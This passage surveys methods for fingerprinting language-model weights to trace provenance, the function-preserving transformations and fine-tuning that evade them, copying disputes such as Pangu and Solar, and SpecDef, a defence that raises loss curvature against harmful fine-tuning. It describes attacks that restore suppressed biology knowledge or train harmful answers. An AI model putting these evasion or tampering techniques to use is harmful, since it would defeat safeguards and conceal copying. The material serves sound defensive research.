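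The use of tokens makes false accusations possible. In *SELF*, a search over token sequences raised the similarity between the HuRef features of Llama 2 and the unrelated Qwen1.5-7B from 28% to 95%, without changing either model. This only works if the accuser can choose the tokens, so an auditor should be able to prevent it by insisting on the standard rule for choosing them.

### Singular values of the products

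An auditor can also remove the effect of the permutation P without using any tokens, by computing singular values. Multiplying a matrix on either side by an orthogonal matrix leaves its singular values unchanged, so PᵀW_QW_KᵀP has the same singular values as W_QW_Kᵀ whether P is a permutation or any other orthogonal matrix.

Wang and colleagues' GhostSpec computes the singular values of W_QW_Kᵀ and W_VW_O in every layer. It keeps only the largest ones, and the number it keeps is the effective rank, an estimate of how many singular values matter. (Four values have an effective rank of 4 if they are equal, and close to 1 if one is much larger than the rest.) It then rescales the kept values to run from 0 to 1 and computes the mean squared difference between two models' values. An alignment step pairs up the models' layers and can skip some, since a copier may have deleted or added layers.

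GhostSpec needs the products of attention matrices to recognize a disguised model. Wang's team disguised the chat version of Llama 2 with permutations and rescalings. GhostSpec, which reports a relation at 0.85 or higher, scored the disguised model's similarity to the original at 0.98. When the team instead took the singular values of the four attention matrices separately, the score was 0.26.

On 55 pairs of models, GhostSpec reached an F1 score of 0.987. F1 combines the share of related pairs that a method detects with the share of its detections that are correct, and has a maximum of 1. Wang and colleagues chose the threshold on those same pairs, which inflates the score, but the same threshold also correctly classified all 12 new pairs they tested from the Qwen2.5 family. A second version of the method, which compares only the trend across layers, nearly misclassified one of the new pairs,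 an unrelated pair that scored 0.6097 against a threshold of 0.61. Extracting the fingerprint of an 8-billion-parameter model takes about two minutes on a consumer graphics card, and comparing two stored fingerprints takes less than a second.

*SELF* uses eigenvalues as well as singular values. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a vector whose direction it doesn't change. The fingerprint consists of the 256 largest singular values of W_QW_Kᵀ and the 256 largest eigenvalues of W_QᵀW_K in each of the first eight layers. Inserting C and permuting the stream turns W_QᵀW_K into CᵀW_QᵀW_KC⁻ᵀ, which has the same eigenvalues. W_QW_Kᵀ also has these eigenvalues, apart from zeros, but W_QᵀW_K is often a smaller matrix. A model counts as a descendant if the absolute differences between its fingerprint and the original model's add up to less than 24.

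In the tests with Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 as parents, every descendant scored below the threshold of 24 and every unrelated model scored above 34. The highest score among the descendants was 23.3, for a heavily pruned version of Llama 2. On LeafBench, a collection of 65 models from seven base models, the method was 99.6% accurate, compared with 98.3% for HuRef. A threshold of 24 worked best on LeafBench, but any value from 22 to 26 gave more than 99% accuracy.

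SELF failed to recognise a model that contains only a small share of another model's weights. It also does not detect when one model has learned from another's outputs. This is correct for a test of weight ancestry, but it may not help a developer whose model's outputs someone has copied. For example, FuseLLM-7B started from the weights of Llama 2 and also learned from the output probabilities of two other models. Its distance from Llama 2 was 0.4, and its distances from the other two were 56 and 45.

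The two spectral methods gave conflicting results for the value–output matrices. In the SELF experiments, neither these matrices nor the last eight layers separated descendants from unrelated models. Wang and colleagues found that adding the value–output products improved the separation, but they compared different layers and used a different distance, which may account for the conflict.

Fingerprints based on singular values could lead to false accusations of copying, a risk these experiments do not measure. Two randomly initialized matrices of the same shape have nearly the same singular values up to scale, even though their entries are unrelated. A spectral fingerprint therefore mostly reflects what training did to the weights, whereas the provenance tests of Zhu and colleagues rely on the random starting values. As a result, two models that differ only in their random start might have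 similar spectra. The unrelated models in the GhostSpec and SELF tests generally came from different developers, who used different data and training recipes, so they were easier to tell apart than two models that differ only in their random start.

### Matching coordinates through the embeddings

*AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with HuRef, uses neuron matching on the residual stream instead of a product in which every transformation cancels. Each row of an embedding matrix belongs to a token and each column to a coordinate of the stream. Two models usually share many tokens, so an auditor can put those rows in the same order and match the columns of one matrix to those of the other. AWM solves this as an assignment problem, using the absolute value of the cosine similarity. It then reads off the signs, because flipping the sign of a coordinate throughout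 a model also preserves its function. About 100 shared tokens are enough for the matching.

AWM next puts the rows of the query and key matrices in matching order and compares them by centred kernel alignment (CKA). For a query matrix, CKA compares the table W_QW_Qᵀ of one model with that of the other, after centring both. If U is a rotation, then

(W_QU)(W_QU)ᵀ = W_QUUᵀW_Qᵀ = W_QW_Qᵀ,

so rotating the queries inside a head has no effect. CKA also ignores the overall size of a matrix. The final score is an average over all the query and key matrices.

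AWM separated 60 related pairs from 90 unrelated ones without error. No unrelated pair scored above 1.5%. AWM's advantage over HuRef was largest for models with very long further training, such as Qwen2.5-Coder, which its developers had trained on another 5.5 trillion tokens. HuRef's score for that model and its parent was 0.57 standard deviations from the average for unrelated pairs, too close to indicate a relation. AWM's score was 135 standard deviations from the average. AWM's weakest result was 12 standard deviations, for the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, which Meta made by pruning a larger model.

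There were no false alarms in 90 pairs, but the true false-alarm rate could still be around 3%, and the pairs are not independent because they reuse the same 20 models. The large gap between the two groups of scores is better evidence than the count of false alarms.

AWM is invariant to fewer changes than the product methods. Rotary position encoding allows a copier to stretch a pair of query coordinates and shrink the corresponding key coordinates, as well as rotate both. Stretching some pairs more than others changes W_QW_Qᵀ. Zeng and colleagues also leave out rotations of the residual stream, because they prove that a rotation generally can't pass through RMSNorm. Their proof holds while RMSNorm's unequal gains stay in place, but not once someone has merged the gains into the next matrices, as in SliceGPT. Each column of a rotated embedding matrix is a mixture of the old columns, so no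 one-to-one assignment can undo the change. An auditor could instead compute the rotation that best maps one embedding matrix onto the other, a standard problem with an exact solution.

### Spectra of single matrices

Two methods from 2026 again analyze matrices one at a time. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses only W_gate, from the gated feed-forward layers. The method computes the effective rank of each layer's W_gate from its 128 largest singular values, then averages these ranks within eight successive groups of layers. The similarity of two models is the squared correlation between their lists of eight averages.

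W_gate is a good choice of matrix because a copier can only reorder its columns, not rescale them as they can those of W_up. Reordering the columns doesn't change the singular values.

In 29 comparisons, models from the same family scored at least 0.97, and compressed or otherwise modified descendants scored at least 0.91. No unrelated pair scored above 0.23. The gap is large, but each score is a squared correlation between two lists of only eight numbers. Random, unrelated lists of that length would score above 0.5 about once in 20 pairs. Real models may also share a general trend from the early layers to the late ones, which would make chance matches more common. Because the correlation is squared, even exactly opposite trends would count as a perfect match.

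Zhang, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*, read seven matrices in each layer and summarise how quickly the large values in each one tail off. If λ₁ ≤ … ≤ λₙ are the eigenvalues of WᵀW, which are the squared singular values of W, and k is half of n, they compute

α = 1 + k / Σᵢ ln(λₙ₋ᵢ₊₁ / λₙ₋ₖ), where i runs from 1 to k.

In one illustration, α was about 2.85 for both Llama 3.1 and its descendant Tulu 3, and clearly different for Llama 2. Zhang and colleagues compare two models by checking, for each of the seven kinds of matrix, whether α ranks the layers in the same order in both.

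They prove that multiplying W by a positive constant and by a rotation on either side doesn't change α. The constant cancels in the ratios, and the rotations don't affect the λs. The proof covers permutations, but not an invertible matrix C that stretches some directions more than others, or different scaling factors for different neurons in W_up and W_down. GhostSpec's poor result with separate attention matrices suggests that such changes matter in practice, although a comparison of ranks may be less sensitive to them.

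### The test of the normalisation gains

All six methods still work after the residual stream is permuted. Moving scale between a normalisation gain and the matrices that follow it also preserves the model's function, but is a harder test.

Suppose the stream has two coordinates, both gains are 1, and W_QW_Kᵀ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its singular values are 4 and 1. Doubling the first gain and halving the first row of W_Q, W_K and W_V leaves the model's outputs unchanged, but it halves the 4 twice, once through W_Q and once through W_K, so both singular values are now 1.

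Multiplying the gains back into the matrices solves the problem. Let G be the diagonal matrix of gains. If a diagonal matrix A changes G to GA, it changes W_Q to A⁻¹W_Q and W_K to A⁻¹W_K, so

GA · A⁻¹W_QW_KᵀA⁻¹ · AG = GW_QW_KᵀG.

In the example, the first entry becomes 2 × 1 × 2 = 4 again. The corresponding products are GW_VW_O for values and outputs and GW_gate for the gate, where G contains the gains of the normalisation layer before each. The singular values of these products also stay the same when someone merges the gains and then rotates the stream.

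None of the six methods includes the gains in its formula. Most are unaffected by the overall scale of a matrix, which helps if every gain changes by the same factor but not if different coordinates change by different factors. HuRef's M_a, M_b and M_f can therefore all change while the model's function stays the same. Zhu and colleagues also reported function-preserving transformations that evade HuRef.

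The table shows what else each method can withstand once an auditor has multiplied in the gains.

| Method | What it compares | Rotation of the stream | Matrices inserted in a head | Rescaled feed-forward neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuRef | Products between token embeddings | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GhostSpec | Singular values of attention products | Yes | Yes | Not read |
| SELF | Singular values and eigenvalues of query–key products | Yes | Yes | Not read |
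| AWM | Matched query and key matrices | No | Rotations only | Not read |
| He and colleagues | Effective rank of W_gate | Yes | Not read | Not possible in W_gate |
| Zhang and colleagues | Tails of the spectra of seven matrices | Yes | Rotations only | No |

Leaving out the gains may do little harm when nobody is trying to evade the test. The SELF experiments included versions of Llama 2 pruned with SliceGPT, which merges the gains. Even with a quarter of the model pruned, the distance stayed below the threshold of 24. But someone who deliberately shifts the scale isn't limited to the gains that training produced.

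Models that normalise their queries and keys need another correction. Doubling one head's W_Q leaves the output of such a model unchanged, but it doubles that head's contribution to W_QW_Kᵀ and so changes the singular values of the whole product. An auditor could avoid this by rescaling each head's matrices to a standard size before multiplying them. This takes very little computation, but it would require new thresholds, as would multiplying in the gains.

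### Attempts to train a fingerprint away

A copier can also try to change an invariant fingerprint by further training, at the risk of damaging the model. The SELF experiments simulated an attacker who knew the method and fine-tuned Llama 2 to move its fingerprint as far as possible from the original. The distance was still below 17 when the model had become much worse at predicting text, as measured by perplexity.

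In a second experiment, the attacker tried to make Llama 2 pass for Qwen2.5-7B. The attack raised the model's perplexity on one standard test to 4,071, where anything above 60 counted as unacceptable. The model's distance from Llama 2 was still only about 6, compared with about 53 from Qwen. Wang and colleagues tried a similar attack against GhostSpec with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and had difficulty changing the singular values much without hurting performance.

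These results are encouraging, but they cover only a few training objectives, and a more patient attacker might do better. They also don't apply to an attacker who shifts scale between the gains and the matrices, since that changes the fingerprint without raising perplexity.

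## Matching neurons and comparing activations

To interpret a similarity score, an auditor needs to know how high unrelated models score. Most fingerprinting methods set their thresholds using a sample of unrelated models, which may not resemble the models in dispute. The exact provenance test of Zhu and colleagues instead uses permutation symmetry to set its threshold, by comparing the suspect model with shuffled copies of the developer's model.

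### Shuffled copies as a yardstick

The test relies on two facts about ordinary training. Random starting weights are equally likely in every neuron order, and shuffling the neurons before training has the same effect as shuffling them afterwards:

π(A(θ₀)) = A(π(θ₀)).

Here θ₀ is the starting weights, A is the whole training run and π is a permutation of the neurons in a layer. Common training algorithms meet this condition because they apply the same update rule to every neuron. An algorithm that gave neuron 1 a higher learning rate than neuron 2 would violate it.

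A shuffled copy of a trained model is therefore exactly as likely as the model itself. Let θ₁ be the developer's model, θ₂ the suspect and φ any measure of similarity. The developer computes φ(θ₁, θ₂), then shuffles θ₁ at random T times and computes each copy's similarity to θ₂. If the models are unrelated, the original has no special status among the T + 1 versions, so its score is equally likely to take any rank. The p-value is

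p = (1 + number of shuffled copies that score at least as high) / (T + 1),

with ties broken at random. With 99 copies, the lowest possible value is 0.01, and an unrelated suspect has a 1% chance of getting it.

This test can make an otherwise unreliable measure useful. Earlier researchers had found that the plain distance between two models' weights is sometimes larger for related models than for unrelated ones. When Zhu's team used 99 shuffles to convert that distance into p-values, every related pair among their 21 models had a p-value of 0.01.

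Smaller p-values would take many more shuffles, so the main version of the test scores the best pairing of neurons directly, using the cosine similarity of their W_up weights. If π(i) is the partner of neuron i in a layer of h neurons, the rank correlation between the pairing and the original order is

r = 1 − 6 Σᵢ (π(i) − i)² / (h(h² − 1)).

With four neurons, the pairing 1, 2, 4, 3 gives r = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8, and the pairing 3, 1, 4, 2 gives r = 0. For unrelated models every pairing is equally likely, so a standard formula converts r into a p-value without shuffling. Each layer's neuron order is independent of the others, so the p-values of a model's 32 layers are also independent and Fisher's method can combine them into one.

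This version found all 69 related pairs and linked the leaked Miqu to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. Two other models of that size, Llama 3.1 and Palmyra-Fin, had p-values of 0.57 and 0.54. The test can't show which of two related models was derived from the other, or whether both were derived from a third.

### Why a later shuffle voids the test

If the suspect model's owner has shuffled its neurons, the developer's original model is no better aligned with the suspect than the shuffled copies are. A better measure of similarity wouldn't help, because the suspect's neuron order no longer contains any information about its origin.

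Zhu and colleagues confirmed this by disguising Llama 2 and two of its descendants with rotations, rescalings and changes to the normalisation gains. The exact test gave p-values of 0.52, 0.69 and 0.77. The changed gains disturb HuRef's invariant terms, which had similarities of at most 0.16, about the same as for unrelated models.

They also tried to undo the rotation by computing the rotation that best maps a weight matrix of the first model onto the corresponding matrix of the second. They judged this method unreliable because it also aligned unrelated models.

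### Two pairings that must agree

In a gated feed-forward layer, each neuron computes one number from its column of W_gate and another from its column of W_up. In the robust test of Zhu and colleagues, an auditor runs both models on the same text, pairs their neurons by the gate numbers, and separately pairs them by the up numbers.

Suppose a copy has three neurons in shuffled order. The gate values might give the pairing 3, 1, 2 instead of the original order 1, 2, 3, and the up values should then give the same pairing. The layer multiplies each neuron's gate value by its up value, so the copier can't shuffle the gate and up columns differently without changing the layer's output.

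Comparing activations instead of weights also works when the residual stream has been rotated or scale has been moved between the normalisation gains and the matrices, since neither changes the gate and up activations. The robust test gave p-values below 2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ for all three disguised models.

The published test could mismatch neurons whose W_up column and W_down row have both changed sign. An auditor can avoid this by using the absolute value of the cosine similarity to pair neurons.

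The robust test has no exact guarantee against false alarms. A neuron's gate and up weights train together, so the two pairings could agree slightly even between unrelated models, for example if some neurons in both models respond strongly in both branches. In practice, the values for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as true p-values would be. But 141 pairs are too few to show how often an unrelated pair would get a value as low as one in a million.

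### Replaced layers and pruned models

To check how well the test works when a layer has been rewritten in an unknown way, Zhu's team replaced one feed-forward layer of Vicuna, a model derived from Llama 2, with a randomly initialized layer that had twice as many neurons. They then trained the new layer to imitate the old one's outputs on random inputs. They repeated the experiment for each of the 32 layers.

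The robust test still linked every new layer to its counterpart in Llama 2. The p-value was about 10⁻¹⁷⁴ or lower for 31 of the 32 layers. It was about 10⁻²⁶ for layer 31, where the new layer approximated the old one poorly.

The new neurons were not derived from the old ones, but they could still resemble them if a layer's function largely determines its neurons, as it provably does in some simple networks. Imitating the function would then produce similar neurons in a new order. The result suggests that it would also be hard to evade the test with an unknown method of rewriting a layer. However, the experiment replaced only one layer at a time and left the rest of the model unchanged.

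The same effect allows the test to be used on models without gates, such as GPT-2. For each model, the auditor trains a gated layer to imitate one of the model's layers, then compares the two imitations. GPT-2 and a fine-tuned version of it scored 3 × 10⁻⁶¹, while GPT-2 and its separately trained predecessor scored 0.36.

Comparing every layer of one model with every layer of another can show how a developer made a smaller model from a larger one. Meta had said it pruned Llama 3.1 8B to produce Llama 3.2 3B. The robust test matched the smaller model's 28 layers to all the layers of the larger one except 11, 17, 23 and 29. In the first layer, the 8,192 neurons that Meta kept were spread across the original 14,336.

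### Similarity between activations

Instead of pairing neurons, an auditor can ask whether two models respond to the same set of texts in similar ways. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *REEF*, do this with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which AWM applies to weight matrices. Let X have one row for each of n texts, containing the first model's activations at some layer, and let Y be the same for the second model. The tables K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ record how similar each model's responses to any two texts are. With H = I − 11ᵀ/n, which subtracts averages,

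CKA = tr(KHLH) / √(tr(KHKH) · tr(LHLH)).

CKA can compare models with different numbers of coordinates, because both tables are n × n. Rotating the basis of the residual stream has no effect, because rotations cancel in both tables. Symmetries inside an attention or feed-forward block don't alter the stream. In a model with RMSNorm, CKA is therefore invariant to all the usual symmetries, including the changes to normalisation gains that defeat HuRef.

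In the REEF experiments, the average similarity to Llama 2 was 0.96 for its descendants and 0.24 for unrelated models. Llemma scored 0.996 even after very long further training.

Other researchers have found much higher scores for unrelated models. *FNF* reports a CKA of 0.86 between Qwen2.5-7B and GLM-4-9B, and 0.91 between ChatGLM2-6B and Llama 3 8B. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* applied REEF's settings to 14 models from seven families, and every unrelated pair scored above 0.5, the usual threshold for a match.

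Part of the problem is statistical bias. Random vectors with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so both tables look alike, with large numbers on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere. For n random vectors with d coordinates, CKA is about d/(d + n). With 200 texts and 8,192 coordinates, this gives 0.976, the same value the researchers measured on random data. A standard correction lowered the measured value to 0.001.

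On real models, the correction reduced the average CKA for unrelated pairs only from 0.72 to 0.65. Most of the remaining similarity seems to come from training. Seven unrelated models had an average corrected CKA of 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the same architectures with random weights. Models trained on similar text apparently learn to represent it similarly. After correction, the base version of Qwen3-1.7B was slightly closer to the separately trained Qwen2.5-7B than to its own instruction-tuned version.

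### Other patterns of activity

*FNF* borrows a technique from brain imaging. It finds groups of residual-stream coordinates that tend to be active together, averages each group's activity at every token, and correlates the groups in one model with those in the other. Each model has 64 groups, and the score is the highest of the 64 × 64 average correlations. Permuted copies scored above 0.997. The published tests covered only permutation and scaling. A rotation could be a bigger problem because it would mix the coordinates that make up each group.

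*ATTNDIFF* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures how attention changes when one word in a sentence changes, for example from "parallel lines never intersect" to "parallel lines always intersect". It takes the three largest singular values of the change in each head's attention weights, then uses CKA to compare two models over 60 such sentence pairs. Function-preserving rewrites of the attention matrices leave the attention weights unchanged, and CKA ignores the order of the heads.

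TrFP, the method in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, measures how far each layer moves the residual stream. If h_l is the stream's vector after l layers, the fingerprint records, for each text,

- the relative size of the layer's update, ‖h_(l+1) − h_l‖ / ‖h_l‖
- the change in this ratio from the previous layer
- the total distance from the start, ‖h_(l+1) − h_0‖.

These quantities are all lengths or ratios of lengths, so reordering the coordinates does not change them. The published proof covers permutations, but rotations preserve lengths too.

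*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* compares five of these methods on the same models. The permutation column shows the similarity between Llama 3.1 8B and a copy whose feed-forward neurons, attention coordinates and residual stream have been permuted.

| Method | What it compares | Permuted copy | Related models, average | Unrelated models, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | Cosine similarity | 0.04 | 0.91 | 0.03 |
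| HuRef | Invariant products of weights | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.00 |
| REEF | Activations | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| AttnDiff | Changes in attention | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| TrFP | Sizes of layer updates | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.25 |

With a shared threshold of 0.5, TrFP classified all 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs correctly. REEF wrongly matched every unrelated pair, and AttnDiff 71% of them. AttnDiff would have done better with a higher threshold, because its related models scored well above 0.5. HuRef made no false matches but missed 6% of the related pairs.

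The AttnDiff experiments had given more favourable results, with several unrelated models scoring below 0.23 against Llama 2. But even in those experiments, a threshold of 0.25 produced 8 false matches among 33 unrelated models.

Activation fingerprints also depend on the choice of texts, so an owner can keep those texts secret. In one experiment, an attacker who knew how TrFP works fine-tuned two models to change their fingerprints. Similarity to the original fell almost to −1 on the attacker's texts but stayed above 0.5 on the owner's private texts. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern with AttnDiff, though they tested only one pair of models and a short training run.

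### What did REEF permute?

In the REEF experiments, the rival methods gave very different results under permutation. HuRef scored 0.19 for Llama 2 and its permuted copy. A method that compares logits, the scores a model gives to possible next tokens, gave a similarity of 0 for Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen1.5. But in the TrFP experiments, HuRef's score stayed at 1.0000 for both models tested, under every kind of permutation and with three random seeds.

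The logit result cannot come from a function-preserving change. Such a change leaves every logit the same apart from rounding, so the similarity should have been almost exactly 1.

Zhang and colleagues write that they permuted the columns of "both their weight matrices and feature representations". They may have recorded the activations and logits first and then shuffled their columns. Shuffling the columns of the logits gives each token another token's score, which would explain the zeros. This procedure would also guarantee REEF's perfect score, since CKA ignores column order. Alternatively, they may have permuted weight matrices without making the compensating changes elsewhere, which would have broken the models.

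The text describes a general collapse, but HuRef scores were 0.98 for Mistral and 0.99 for Qwen1.5. Only Llama 2 scored low, at 0.19. A valid permutation leaves HuRef's terms unchanged in all three models, so the low score probably reflects a mistake or an incomplete permutation.

REEF's scaling test is valid but easy, because it multiplied everything by 0.8 and a uniform factor can't change a cosine similarity or a CKA score. Scaling different coordinates by different factors would have been a harder test for the weight-based methods.

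Published scores for a rival method can also depend on who implemented it. HuRef's similarity score for Llama 2 and Llemma was 0.23 in the REEF experiments, 0.51 in the AttnDiff experiments and 0.02 in the TrFP experiments.

### The Pangu and Solar disputes

Two public accusations of copying relied on much simpler statistics. In 2025, critics accused Huawei of deriving its Pangu Pro model from Alibaba's Qwen, because the standard deviations of the two models' attention weights varied similarly from layer to layer. Huawei denied it. In January 2026, a critic pointed to the similar normalisation gains of Solar Open, from the South Korean company Upstage, and a GLM model from the Chinese company Zhipu. Upstage said it had trained Solar Open from scratch.

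Cosine similarity is a poor way to compare normalisation gains. The gains usually start at 1 and often stay positive and fairly close together, so any two lists of them point in nearly the same direction. For example, (1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0) and (1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 0.9) have a cosine similarity of 4/4.02, or 0.995, although the gains that differ from 1 are in different places. Subtracting the average from each list gives (0.1, −0.1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.1, −0.1), whose cosine similarity is 0.

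For long, unrelated lists with the same average m and standard deviation s, the cosine similarity is about

1 / (1 + (s/m)²).

If the gains typically differ from their average by 10%, this is 0.99. Even at 30% it is 0.92.

The shuffling method of Zhu and colleagues would expose the problem. If one shuffles the first model's gains and the similarity is still 0.99, the original 0.99 is not evidence of copying. A high correlation after subtracting the averages would be much stronger evidence, provided it was also well above the correlations for shuffled copies. A low correlation would not rule out copying, because anyone who has the file can reorder the gains or move scale out of them.

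Shuffling a matrix's rows and columns doesn't change the standard deviation of its entries, so a copier can't use permutation to hide a match in the standard deviations used in the Pangu dispute. But this also means that shuffled copies are useless as a baseline, because they all get the same score as the original. The same is true for any permutation-invariant measure, including CKA and TrFP. An auditor has to measure how similar unrelated models are instead, ideally using models with similar architectures and training recipes.

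Curves with one value per layer can also match just because they share a general trend. The sequences 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1, 4, 9, 16 have a correlation of 0.98 because both rise. Neither statistic can settle its dispute either way. An auditor who had both weight files and could apply the robust neuron-matching test to the models' feed-forward layers would get much stronger evidence.

### No agreed definition of derivation

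Even a perfect test would leave some disputes open, because people disagree about what makes one model a derivative of another. Cisco, which has published a tool for tracing models, says the industry has no consistent definition. Its proposal, the Model Provenance Constitution, requires a chain of derivation between the two models' trained weights, so sharing an architecture, a tokenizer or training data isn't enough.

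Cisco counts distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, as derivation. Zhu and colleagues count a distilled model as independent if it started from its own random weights. FuseLLM-7B started from Llama 2 and also learned from the outputs of MPT-7B, so it descends from MPT-7B under Cisco's definition but not under that of Zhu and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues treated REEF's score of 0.62 for FuseLLM-7B and MPT-7B as a successful detection, but it would be a false alarm under Zhu and colleagues' definition.

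The definitions also conflict over models that start from the same random weights and then train separately. Zhu and colleagues' null hypothesis requires independent starting weights, so such models are not independent by their definition. Cisco says that a shared random seed doesn't make two models related.

Models of different sizes from one family are also difficult to classify. *FNF* treats a correlation of 0.54 between the 7-billion- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 as a correct sign of family membership. Cisco classes such models as independent unless one inherited weights from the other. That distinction could decide a licence dispute, since a company may use the same recipe for several models without reusing any weights.

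Cisco labels the models independent when the evidence is ambiguous. A false accusation does harm immediately, while a later licence audit or manual review may still catch a derivative model that the first check missed.

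## Resistance to harmful fine-tuning

The developer of an open-weight model has to build in any resistance to harmful fine-tuning before release because, as *TamperBench* (2026) points out, the developer cannot enforce a defence on people who train their own copies. They can also apply a function-preserving transformation to the weights before training, which can change how quickly the model learns.

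### Why equivalent weights train differently

Gradient descent, the basic training algorithm, updates each weight by subtracting the slope of the loss with respect to that weight, multiplied by a step size that the trainer chooses. A weight's slope usually depends on the values of the other weights, so rescaling the weights can change it.

Take a model with two weights that computes abx, and the loss

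L(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)².

The settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function with zero loss, but they differ in curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. Wherever ab = 1, the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) has rows (b², 1) and (1, a²). Its eigenvalues are 0, for the direction along the orbit, and a² + b², so the largest curvature is 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1). Near a minimum, gradient descent is stable only if the step size is below 2 divided by the largest curvature, because with a larger step each correction overshoots by more than the error it corrects. The limit on the step size therefore falls from 1 at (1, 1) to about 0.02 at (10, 0.1).

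Rescaling can hinder or help fine-tuning, depending on the step size. Suppose someone fine-tunes both copies toward ab = 2. With a step size of 0.1, one step moves the original from (1, 1) to (1.1, 1.1), raising the product to 1.21. The same step moves the rescaled copy from (10, 0.1) to (10.01, 1.1), and its product overshoots to 11.01. But with a step size of 0.01, the rescaled copy reaches 2.0002 in one step, while the original reaches only 1.02.

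Rescaling a and b becomes a real obstacle when the model also has weights that need large steps. For example, a third weight c might have its own loss ½(c − 1)², which has a curvature of 1. A step size of 0.5 halves the error in c in one step. If the rescaled a and b force the trainer to use a step size of 0.01, halving the error takes 69 steps.

Not every symmetry has this effect. If a symmetry multiplies the list of weights θ by a matrix A, then gradient descent on the rewritten model does the same as the following update on the original:

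θ → θ − ηA⁻¹A⁻ᵀ∇L(θ),

where η is the step size and ∇L the gradient. For permutations, sign flips and rotations, A⁻¹A⁻ᵀ is the identity, so plain gradient descent doesn't notice them. Rescaling a by α and b by 1/α divides a's steps by α² and multiplies b's by α². (Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, adapts the step for each coordinate separately, so a rotation can affect it too.)

### The argument about flat minima

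In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) used this freedom to challenge a popular explanation of why neural networks do well on data they were not trained on, which is that training tends to find flat minima, where the loss stays low even if the weights change a little. They proved that rescaling a ReLU network's weights can make the largest curvature at a minimum arbitrarily large, provided the Hessian there is not zero, without changing the function or its performance on new data. Another measure of flatness, the volume of the surrounding region where the loss stays nearly as low, is infinite for every minimum they considered.

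Sharpness measures were still the best predictors of generalisation in a 2019 comparison of more than 40 measures, cited in *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021). Ordinary training probably doesn't produce scales as lopsided as those in the counterexamples.

Researchers have also looked for measures of sharpness that symmetries can't change. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) uses two that don't change under the rescalings of Dinh and colleagues. In *Hide & Seek*, Da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025) argue that transformers need more than this, because attention has much richer symmetries. They redefine sharpness on a space in which equivalent weight settings count as one point. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) proves a chain of results leading from this kind of flatness to generalisation.

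The problem also affects robustness certificates, which bound how much a classifier's output can change. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026) proves that adding the same vector to every row of a classifier's last matrix can push one such bound to infinity, even though the classifier's probabilities stay the same.

### SpecDef

A developer can turn the objection of Dinh and colleagues into a defence by publishing a version of the model with very high curvature. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called SpecDef, short for spectral deformation. An earlier workshop paper, *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation*, described the method as a lock on training for any task.

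The paper considers two other ways to slow an attacker down. A developer could look for a bad local minimum that training can't escape, but these are rare in deep networks and hard to find. The developer could also move the weights far from any setting that does well on the harmful task, but a pretrained model is already close to such settings. The remaining option is to increase the curvature of the loss. Even for the best possible method that uses only gradients, the guaranteed number of steps grows with the square root of the largest curvature, so 10,000 times the curvature means about 100 times the steps. The required step size may also become so small that updates have no numerical effect.

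Curvature takes a lot of compute to calculate for a large model, but Rosati and colleagues proved a lower bound on it that depends on the weight matrices. In a three-layer network, a change to the first layer passes through the second before it reaches the third. The second derivatives that involve the first and third layers therefore contain the second layer's matrix as a factor. Raising that matrix's largest singular value raises the bound, unless the matrix's main directions are badly aligned with those of the neighbouring factors.

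SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values of a few chosen matrices by a large number α and adds a linear layer next to each one to compensate. If a matrix has singular values 2 and 1, for example, SpecDef with α = 1,000 can turn them into 2,000 and 1, and the added layer then shrinks the first direction by a factor of 1,000. Because of the added layers, this is an enlargement of the model and not a symmetry in the strict sense. (The paper also allows compensation across a ReLU-like activation function without a new layer. That works for scaling a whole matrix, but generally not for stretching only some directions, because ReLU doesn't commute with a matrix that mixes neurons.)

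In the main experiments, the researchers enlarged the top 25 singular values in five randomly chosen layers of Llama-3.1-8B, then attacked the model three times at each of several learning rates. A run ended when the model scored above 60% on the harmful task or when its perplexity doubled. They call the second outcome divergence and count it as a success for the defence, because it leaves the attacker with a damaged model.

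In the first attack, the attacker tried to restore knowledge of dangerous biology that another method had suppressed in the model. This knowledge was measured with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test used as a proxy for knowledge relevant to biological weapons. The other two attacks trained models to give harmful answers, and the one on GPT-OSS-20B used low-rank adapters.

| Attack | Steps to succeed without SpecDef | α = 1,000 | α = 10,000 | α = 1,000,000 |
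|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, biology | 26–120 | All runs diverged except some at the lowest learning rate | All diverged | All diverged |
| Llama-3.1-8B, harmful answers | 40–293 | Some diverged | All diverged at the highest rate, some at the others | All diverged |
| GPT-OSS-20B, harmful answers | 193–580 | All diverged at the highest rate, some at the others | All diverged | Not reported |

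A multiplier that is too small can help the attacker. At the lowest learning rate, the attack on the unprotected GPT-OSS-20B took 580 steps. With α = 1,000, the runs ended after 16 steps on average with a mean harmfulness score of 67%, although at least one had diverged. This is the same effect as in the two-weight example, where the rescaled copy almost reached its target in one small step.

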